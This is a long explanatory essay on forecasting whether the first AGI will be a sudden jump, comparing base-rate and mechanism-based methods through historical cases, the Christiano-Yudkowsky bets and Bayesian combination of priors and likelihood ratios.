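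The two groups also expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests soon, and thought it might still regularly fail at everyday tasks. Less than a year later, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, helped by OpenAI's preferred settings. Halperin spent part of that weekend getting the slightly older GPT-5.6 to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to sit with it for three hours.

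## How well has each approach forecast new technologies and AI?

Psychologists and economists have often compared base-rate forecasts with detailed plans, mostly for ordinary work such as student theses and railway lines. Nobody has run a similar test of mechanism-based forecasts for technologies that didn't exist yet, so the only evidence on those is a few famous cases. Some forecasts about AI can now be checked, including some that Christiano and Yudkowsky made in 2021.

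### Textbooks, theses and railways

In the mid-1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a small team in Israel writing a school curriculum on decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote his own estimate, but hadn't used it. The team finished eight years later.

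Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the source of the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the same error in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average, but took 56. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they still predicted an average of 49 days.

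In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published a comparison of forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten went over budget. The average overrun was 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. Forecasts hadn't improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg later helped the British government turn such data into a standard correction. Planners who wanted no more than a one-in-five chance of overspending on a railway had to add 57 per cent to their estimate.

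Flyvbjerg suspected that many planners had understated costs on purpose to get their projects approved. Base rates correct for both deliberate understatement and honest optimism, so they may look better in this field than they would among forecasters who are all trying to be accurate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own field. Forecasts of AGI based on a single theory of intelligence may be unreliable for the same reason.

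From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock co-led a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency funded. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. An hour of training, which included how to look for comparable cases, made their forecasts about 10 per cent more accurate. Tetlock called the best 2 per cent of volunteers "superforecasters". They typically start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case.

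Forecasters in these studies usually had many close precedents. Flyvbjerg had 58 railways to compare a new one with, and the curriculum expert could remember several teams that had done almost the same work as his own. The research is strong evidence for using base rates when such cases exist, but it offers much less guidance when the nearest cases are as remote as steam pumps and *Homo erectus*.

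### What people now call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of jumps, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people were using this research to justify methods it had never tested. He listed what he had heard people call the outside view, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model of when AGI will arrive appeared on both this list and his list of things people call the inside view. He guessed that only a fifth of the people who said "outside view" were using a reference class.

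One of his examples was correcting for bias. Someone who thinks AI enthusiasts get carried away might add ten years to the enthusiasts' forecasts and call the result the outside view. But those ten years come from intuition, whereas Kahneman's expert could base his correction on the record of other teams.

Kokotajlo had heard somebody argue that people can only understand an AGI takeoff by using the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count. He also denied that Tetlock recommends the common method of mixing an inside and an outside view with weights chosen by intuition.

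He wanted people to stop using both terms. One reader replied that the distinction between looking for patterns and reasoning about causes is still useful, and kept using the terms without assuming that science favours either method. That seems fair, as long as people don't cite Tetlock to support a hunch.

### Nitrogen, lithium and copper

The best-known successful forecast of something unprecedented by reasoning about the thing itself is the wartime calculation that a nuclear bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a full version in 1946. The fear was that nitrogen nuclei in very hot air would fuse and heat more air, but the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air radiates it away.

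Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate far higher than was realistic. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the bombs of the time could make a large volume of air. They didn't need to know the fusion rate accurately, because any realistic rate would have widened the margin. They could still have been wrong if they had overlooked some process.

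American bomb designers overlooked a nuclear reaction in 1954. The Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll on 1 March, used a hydrogen bomb whose fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Neutrons split lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and releases another neutron, but the designers had treated lithium-7 as almost inert, although it made up more than half of the lithium. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

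By then, physicists knew far more about nuclear reactions than they had in 1942, but they still left something out of their calculation. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice* (2020) that physicists got one of these two major calculations right and the other wrong.

A theory can seem to rule out something that is possible, as happened with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. In 1957, physicists explained the superconductors known at the time as the result of atomic vibrations binding electrons into pairs, which then move freely. Stronger vibrations should bind the pairs at higher temperatures, but they also tend to make the material unstable. Many physicists therefore came to think that superconductivity would be impossible above about 30 K (−243°C). The record temperature stayed at 23 K from 1973 to 1986.

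In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a copper oxide that began to superconduct at around 35 K, and within a year other researchers had reached 93 K. Electrons in copper oxides appear to pair in a different way, which physicists still don't fully understand. But the limit was also wrong for the original mechanism. In 2015 physicists found that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur superconducts at 203 K under enormous pressure, apparently because of ordinary atomic vibrations. The theory had been right about how the pairs form, but people had drawn too strong a conclusion from it about which materials could exist. Extrapolating from earlier record temperatures would also have failed to predict the rise with copper oxides, which is one of AI Impacts' ten large jumps.

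We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because people remember them for being dramatic. They do suggest that a mechanism-based forecast is safest when it needs only a generous upper limit, and least safe when it depends on having a complete list of the relevant processes. Nobody has an upper limit for AGI that is low enough to be useful.

### The pioneers of AI

Early AI researchers also reasoned from how they thought intelligence works. Muehlhauser (2016) traced their predictions to the original sources. Some of these researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion forty years later, and it could do almost nothing else.

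In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary one. He guessed that this would happen by 1978, and that the machines would then take over the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he had moved his date to 1994, give or take ten years.

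Good's argument resembles Yudkowsky's inference from the small difference between chimpanzees and people. Even if the last steps are short, the argument doesn't help predict the year, because it includes no estimate of how long it will take to build a machine as intelligent as a lizard.

Muehlhauser also found that writers have exaggerated the early hype. Simon's 1960 claim that machines would soon be able to do any work a man can do is often quoted, but alongside it he listed jobs in which he expected people to keep an advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

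In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said they would take more than 50 years. Unless an AI system that existed by 2022 counts as human-level, the first two groups were too early.

People have often cited this history as a reason to discount forecasts of rapid progress in AI. In the 2020s, discounting them would have made them less accurate.

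### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks to humanity, along with nearer events that could test their accuracy. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that occurred.

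| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But better language models produced all four results, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

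The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

In the table, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, who are known for using base rates. That may be because the specialists followed the latest results in AI more closely. The published results don't include how each person arrived at each number, so we can't tell whether the use of base rates made a difference. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use the tournament to judge whose view of AGI deserves more trust.

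Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes part of this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have forecast AI test scores very badly.

People close to the research made similar mistakes. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI results. They expected a score of about 13 per cent on MATH by the middle of 2022, but the best model reached 50 per cent. Steinhardt also had his student Alexander Wei forecast results for July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei recalling that he predicted 30 per cent on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 Wei announced that an OpenAI model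 had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, whose problems are much harder than those in MATH.

FRI has since set up a regular panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These forecasts can't be scored for a long time, but FRI thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

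### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a long time in 2021 looking for a disagreement clear enough to bet on. They both made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils try to solve six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would be able to solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky didn't give a figure.

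In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced experimental models that had solved problems 1 to 5 of the International Math Olympiad. Both models scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Christiano confirmed the result, and that December the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* paid out to those who had bet on yes.

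Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem narrowly held up. He had defined "hardest" as problem 6, with a few exceptions meant to exclude types of problem that suit computers. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But his rule counted problem 3 instead that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows.

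Yudkowsky won by a modest amount. He had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, but both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano had said beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extend, and little money had gone into theorem proving, so a surprise there wouldn't contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He still guessed that losing would lead him to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

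The gold medal also depended on which problems the organisers chose. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With different problems, the same models might have won silver, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

### The signs they named in 2021

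In the September 2021 chats, Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed what signs they would expect to see in each other's version of the future. The log by Christiano and colleagues contains five fairly specific ones.

| Sign | Whose view it would support | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion invested in one model | Christiano's | No known case |
| Ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year | Christiano's, according to Yudkowsky | Nowhere near, and Christiano doesn't expect it |
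| Machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 7% world growth | Yudkowsky's, weakly | Happened, with a mathematician's help |
| One clever idea worth more than four times the computing power | Yudkowsky's | Arguable |
| AGI needs more than "Stack More Layers" | Yudkowsky's | Can't be scored yet |

**Investment.** Yudkowsky said that once somebody had invested more than $50 billion in a model, the world would start to look a little more like the one Christiano expected. His own view allowed for such an investment, but Christiano's predicted it more strongly. Companies rarely publish the cost of a single model. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use across all its models in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier.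 Another fivefold increase would bring that to roughly $29 billion in the first half of 2027. A $50 billion investment in one model is therefore no longer far-fetched, but it hasn't happened yet.

Christiano also said he would be surprised if AI systems could fully replace programmers while investment in improving them stayed small, which would have counted against his view. Instead, AI got much better at programming as investment grew enormously. In 2021, he said that none of the deep learning laboratories was close to paying for itself. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly twice its total computing costs. Both developments fit his expectation that AI would become a large industry before AGI.

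**Programmers' pay.** Yudkowsky suggested that programmers earning $20 million would sound like Christiano's prophecy coming true, but Christiano later said he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn even $10 million. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This doesn't count against either forecaster, because the $20 million figure was Yudkowsky's guess at what Christiano believed.

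**The Riemann Hypothesis** is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and until recently it was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians said that several checking programs had accepted all of it. The world economy is growing at about 3 per cent a year, so the proof came well before growth reached 7 per cent a year.

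Whether a machine proved the Riemann Hypothesis depends on how much human help is allowed. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found the approach of combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude did more than assist, but this isn't quite the automated proof that Christiano had in mind.

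Even if the proof counts, it favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's only slightly. Christiano had given it a one-in-three chance of coming before sustained growth of 7 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 per cent. But Yudkowsky was mainly confident that the growth wouldn't come, because he expected AI to end the world first. He gave the proof itself about a 65 per cent chance if AGI was a long way off and 40 per cent if it was about five years away. The proof was therefore between 1.2 and 2 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. The next day, Christiano said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because 7 per cent growth comes quite late in the development of AI.

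After the announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He had been more careful in 2021, when he said it might be unfairly easy for existing methods even while they still lacked major algorithmic advances needed for AGI. Understanding AI similarly raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky seems to have been right in 2021 that the proof alone can't settle how close AI is to AGI.

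The proof does count against forecasters who went by the usual pace of mathematics. Yudkowsky says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. They had had a warning in October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, who had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime and found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

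Christiano's limit of four times the computing power applied to clever ideas that took little work compared with what the field had already done and that were judged by a measure many people were already trying to improve.

The best candidate since 2021 is the training method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American Olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. Four times the computing power is very unlikely to have improved GPT-4o as much. But o1 also used much more computing power to answer each question, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison in which both models used the same amount.

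On Epoch's broad index, o1 was about half a year ahead of the old trend. If the computing power used for training grew about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, their combined growth was 13.5-fold a year. Half a year of that growth is roughly a factor of 3.7, which is almost exactly on Christiano's line. He could fairly say that this isn't a clear violation, and Yudkowsky could answer that the method went on to produce much larger gains.

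Yudkowsky had anticipated this difficulty, asking what would happen if a new idea worked only slightly better in its first demonstration but was worth a factor of four or ten a couple of years later, after other people had refined it. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in older work. In small experiments, the innovations they tested from 2012 to 2023 explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain over that period. They attributed most of the gain they could explain to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design increases with scale.

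**"Stack More Layers".** Yudkowsky said that AGI wouldn't come from just making networks like GPT-3 bigger. He expected it to take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Leading systems in 2026 aren't just larger copies of GPT-3, because their developers have added training in reasoning and tool use. If one of them is AGI, Yudkowsky can say that reasoning was the insight, but Christiano can call it ordinary progress, since he also expected normal research to produce something unlike GPT-3.

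Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't agree on what counted as a big insight, even in past work. Yudkowsky's example was learning how to train networks with many layers without the signals inside them exploding or dying out. Christiano thought this was a collection of small insights that different people had mostly developed in different places. Without a shared definition, it may never be possible to judge whether this sign has appeared.

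### Trends within AI

Extending a trend in AI is a different method from taking a base rate from bridges and ships, although people call both the outside view. A base rate from other technologies might give Shah's 5 per cent chance that AGI has an immediate and very large effect. No event has tested that estimate yet. Trend forecasts are for a specific quantity and date, so they can be checked much sooner.

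Their best results have been in predicting loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, which developers train their models to reduce. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had less success predicting particular abilities. On one reasoning test, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

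Extrapolating trends in AI capabilities has been useful but has underestimated progress. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. Extending that trend for a year gives about three hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve in February 2026. METR had noticed that progress since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling every four months or so. A forecaster who used the faster trend would have predicted seven or eight hours, but would have had to give one year of data more weight than six.

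Yudkowsky's 2021 description of how trends generally behave has held up fairly well. He said that trends for a fixed technology often break down, while scores on popular tests tend to stay on trend but stop reflecting what the tests were supposed to measure. He thought trends that span several technologies would occasionally bend upwards when somebody invented something as significant as the transformer. Epoch's index did bend upwards around the time reasoning models appeared, but he hadn't said when a bend would come or how large it would be.

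Cotra had suggested testing this with a bet on how many performance measures in a basket would break their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how they would define a break, and they never agreed on terms. Epoch later dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, two years and seven months after her suggestion.

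## How can both kinds of evidence go into one forecast?

Neither method has a good enough record for a forecaster to drop the other, so the practical problem is how to combine them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives, offers a way to do it. The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 5 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and as Yudkowsky explained in *Bayes' rule* (2016),

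**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Statisticians call the odds before seeing the evidence the *prior* and the odds after seeing it the *posterior*. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Shah illustrates this by estimating the probability that Alice has a fake skeleton at home. Suppose 5 per cent of Americans have one, and half of those owners love Halloween, compared with a quarter of everyone else. The ratio is 2, so learning that Alice loves Halloween raises the probability from 5 to about 10 per cent. If owners are 50 times as likely as other people to run a haunted house, learning only that she runs one raises it from 5 to about 72 per cent.

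For AGI, the base rate supplies the prior, and what the forecaster knows about intelligence supplies the likelihood ratio. Shah had found nothing about AI that moved him far from his starting point, which means he put the ratio near 1. Bensinger thought the ratio was so large that the prior hardly matters. The sign over a bookshop is a similar case. If the sign has a ratio of 10,000, a customer can be at least 95 per cent sure of finding books inside, whether one shop in 50 sells them or one in 500.

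### Three priors and four ratios

A forecaster estimating the chance that the first AGI will be a large jump over earlier AI could start from Shah's 5 per cent, or from either of two rates in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015): the 1.4 per cent of new records that were large, robust jumps, or the 32 per cent of measures that had at least one such jump.

| Prior | Ratio of ½ | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 50 |
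|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.7% | 3% | 12% | 42% |
| 5% | 3% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 32% | 19% | 48% | 82% | 96% |

The ratios are only illustrations, since nobody has measured one for AGI. But the table shows that the choice of prior matters as much as the ratio. Raising the prior from 1.4 to 32 per cent multiplies the odds by 33, and raising the ratio from 2 to 50 multiplies them by 25. Someone who starts at 1.4 per cent and has very strong evidence about intelligence ends up at 42 per cent, which is lower than the forecast of someone who starts at 32 per cent and has hardly any such evidence.

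AI Impacts' 1.4 per cent figure is closer to the question than its 32 per cent figure, because it is the chance that one particular advance is a jump. The 32 per cent figure counts a jump at any time in a measure's history. AI Impacts also gives a figure of 4.9 per cent for new records in only those measures that jumped at some point. A forecaster who is sure that AI is prone to jumps could start from 4.9 per cent, which is almost exactly Shah's starting figure.

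Sempere's forecast shows how much the exact event matters. *A prior for technological discontinuities* raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump from about 10 per cent for technologies in general to about 30 per cent for AI, an odds ratio of about 4. He said he hadn't done this "in a principled way", and one reason he gave was that GPT-3 might have been a jump. Readers objected that GPT-3 had followed a known trend, and after looking at the charts Sempere agreed that it probably wasn't a jump in how well models predict text. If GPT-3 was his main reason, his ratio should move back towards 1.

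He also guessed that if AI ever has such a jump, it has about a 2 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The chance of a jump in the two years around the first AGI is then 30 per cent of 4 per cent, or 1.2 per cent. Forecasting a jump when AGI arrives, rather than at any time, therefore lowers the forecast much more than his adjustment for AI raised it. The 1.2 per cent figure assumes that the jump is equally likely in every year. If the jump is the discovery that makes AGI possible, as Yudkowsky expects, both will happen at about the same time and 1.2 per cent is far too low.

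### Getting a ratio from beliefs about intelligence

Few people have an intuition about whether a ratio should be 3 or 30, so it is often easier to split the question into parts. Shah and Bensinger disagreed mainly about whether AGI involves something new in kind. Suppose they both accepted that the chance of a large jump is 50 per cent if AGI does involve something new in kind and 3 per cent if it doesn't.

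| Chance that AGI needs something new in kind | Chance of a large jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 41% |

They would then disagree almost entirely about the left-hand column, so they could stop arguing about steam engines. The middle row gives the same answer as a prior of 5 per cent with a ratio of 2.7.

Writing a disagreement as a ratio doesn't make it precise, however. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* points out that people can only estimate a ratio if they understand each hypothesis well enough to imagine a world in which it is true. Soares noticed in 2021 that the two sides had trouble doing this. Bensinger and Yudkowsky couldn't apply gradualism without wrongly predicting that Steve Jobs would find a successor. Christiano and Karnofsky couldn't apply the opposite view without believing too many startups' claims.

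### Karnofsky's objection

In the last part of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Karnofsky didn't see how he could give the kind of jump that Bensinger and Yudkowsky described a probability above 5 per cent without doing the same for "a kajillion other claims" from startups that say they are about to revolutionise their industries. Those claims also sound plausible in detail and depend on facts about some physical subject. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who has made a great deal of money but has also backed many companies with grand plans for physical products. Karnofsky didn't think any of them had come close to achieving those plans.

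A forecaster who gives a 5 per cent chance to each of a hundred such claims should expect about five to come true. If the claims are independent, the chance that none comes true is 0.6 per cent. If all hundred fail, she should conclude that 5 per cent was too high for claims of that kind.

The record of startups is good evidence against a small team's claim that it will have AGI in three years, but much weaker evidence about how powerful the first AGI will be. Most startups fail because they never build what they promised or can't sell it, whereas the hypothesis here is about how big a step AGI will be if somebody builds it. Similarly, dozens of people built flying machines that never left the ground, and their failures were no help in predicting how far the first successful one would fly.

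It does refute Bensinger's argument that the power of the first AGI is a question about physics and cognition, on which the history of inventions has little bearing. Every startup can say something similar about its own product. If a feature is equally common among claims that failed and claims that succeeded, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't raise the odds that a claim is true. Karnofsky said that all he could offer in support of the jump was "General intelligence is 'different'". He thought his reasons for believing that AI might take over the world were good because they applied to AI and not to a lot of other things.

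A feature of AI should raise the estimate much only if most of the past technologies that failed to jump lacked it. If 90 per cent of the technologies that jumped had the feature and so did 80 per cent of those that didn't, it multiplies the odds of a jump by only about 1.1. If the figures are 60 and 6 per cent, it multiplies the odds by 10.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies much the same test to a list of arguments for a jump in progress, and finds most of them weak. Nearly all software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so having those features doesn't set AGI apart. AI can help to improve AI, but feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. People have invented many simple things without a jump, so intelligence may turn out to be simple without causing one. AI Impacts would find the argument from simplicity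 compelling if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. A large likelihood ratio requires both, because the feature has to be rare among ordinary technologies and common among those that jump.

### The human precedent

Bensinger's main reason for treating AI as special was that general intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans. Part of this reason fails the test, because other technologies have natural examples too. A company that wants to build a fusion power plant can point to the Sun, and early aircraft designers could point to birds. A natural example proves that something is possible, but the first artificial version can still be weak. Birds had been crossing oceans for millions of years by 1903, when the Wright Flyer flew only 260 metres.

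Yudkowsky's narrower argument, from the small difference between chimpanzees and people, does better, because hardly any startup can point to anything comparable.

How much this should raise the odds depends on how surprising the human record would be if intelligence had no sharp threshold. A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* compared this evidence with the discovery that the Sun couldn't be an ordinary fire. That discovery came with a proof, so it justified a very large change in the odds. Nobody has a similar proof that gradual improvement couldn't have produced humans, and accumulated culture is a reasonable alternative explanation for the human record.

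Suppose a forecaster thinks the human record was 60 per cent likely if there is a sharp threshold and 20 per cent likely if there isn't. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises a prior of 5 per cent to 14 per cent. Someone who finds the cultural explanation weak might replace the 20 per cent with 5 per cent, which gives a ratio of 12 and raises the same prior to 39 per cent. Both forecasters should then move some way back towards 5 per cent, because engineers may not build minds the way evolution did.

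AI Impacts would take the precedent more seriously if it learned that individual people are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and that this explains human success better than the ability to share inventions does. These are questions for psychologists and anthropologists, and their answers could change the forecast more than another twenty case studies of ships and bridges would.

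### Weaker predecessors

The gradualists regard AI's existing weaker predecessors as evidence against a jump. AI Impacts illustrates this with a new audio player. Its maker can put it on millions of computers at once, but nothing dramatic happens, because each copy replaces a slightly worse player. Likewise, a hundred thousand copies of an AGI will make little sudden difference if a hundred thousand copies of something nearly as good are already running.

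The 1.4 per cent from AI Impacts is already a rate for technologies with predecessors of some kind, because the researchers could only measure a jump where there was an earlier trend to compare it with. They deliberately left out cases where a measure goes from zero to something for the first time, such as the number of scooters of a new brand on the day the factory opens. Using a ratio below 1 to lower this estimate because AGI has predecessors would therefore count the same evidence twice.

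If a forecaster's prior does include inventions that had no predecessors, the existence of predecessors to AGI can count against a large jump. Suppose such predecessors are half as likely if a large jump is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying this ratio of 1/2 by the ratio of 3 for the human precedent gives 1.5, which raises a prior of 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both given that a large jump is coming and given that it isn't.

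To make a jump smaller, predecessors also have to be able to do some of the same job. Aeroplanes had existed for sixteen years when Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic, but none had made the crossing without stopping, so they didn't make the jump in the record any smaller. Bensinger could say the same of today's AI if it can't do original science in most fields. AI Impacts partly answers this by arguing that if a new technology introduces an important new ability, some older and broader measure should jump as well, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. People have been trying to improve that measure for a very long time, and it rarely jumps.

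### Combining several forecasts

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser recommended that forecasters use several reference classes, weight them by relevance, and then adjust the result for anything they know about the particular case. He compared this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A visitor might consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own liking for Thai food. But if she has just eaten a berry that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should ignore all three.

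There is good evidence that combining forecasts helps. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger combined two forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got smaller errors than either forecast had alone. Robert Clemen reviewed about two hundred studies in 1989 and found that combining usually improved accuracy, and that a simple average often did as well as more complicated weights.

Combining works because some of the errors cancel out. Errors that the forecasts share don't. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, then

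**typical error of the average = typical error of one forecast × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)**

If ten independent forecasts are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, their average is typically wrong by about 3. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by 8, and averaging a thousand forecasts only reduces this to 7.7.

Forecasts of AGI share many assumptions. AI Impacts and Sempere studied eight of the same technologies, and both drew their rates from inventions that, with few exceptions, don't think. If Bensinger is right that thinking machines are different, both rates are wrong for the same reason, and averaging them won't correct the error. Forecasts based on mechanisms have the same weakness when they all rely on the gap between chimpanzees and people.

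The order of the calculation also matters. With a ratio of 10, the three priors give 12, 34 and 82 per cent, which average 43 per cent. If the forecaster averages the priors first, which gives 13 per cent, and then applies the ratio, she gets 60 per cent. The second method is right if she thinks one of the three rates is correct but doesn't know which. Strong evidence for a jump is also evidence that jumps are common in the class she is forecasting, so the highest rate should gain weight.

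Assuming that exactly one reference class is correct may be a mistake, because the first AGI could resemble both a new software version and a new intelligent species. Kristine Monteith and colleagues showed in 2011 that combining computer models often gave better predictions when the method allowed the right answer to be a mixture of models.

Combining the two kinds of evidence also helps people who distrust their own reasoning. After the 2021 logs appeared, Shah listed several reasons to go well below 5 per cent. People had been working on AI for sixty years, nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump, and the jump would have to be exceptionally large. He said these reasons would push him far lower if he ignored the possibility that he was wrong. Suppose a forecaster reaches 0.5 per cent by such an argument, but would say 30 per cent if the argument were badly flawed. If she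 thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of that, her overall estimate should be about 3.5 per cent, most of which comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

### What to write down

Two people who both forecast 10 per cent may have different events in mind, so a forecaster should record how she reached the number. The example below uses illustrative figures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The first AI that can do publishable research in three unrelated sciences is a large jump over the best AI before it |
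| Measure | The longest research project it completes half the time; a large jump is two years of progress at the earlier rate |
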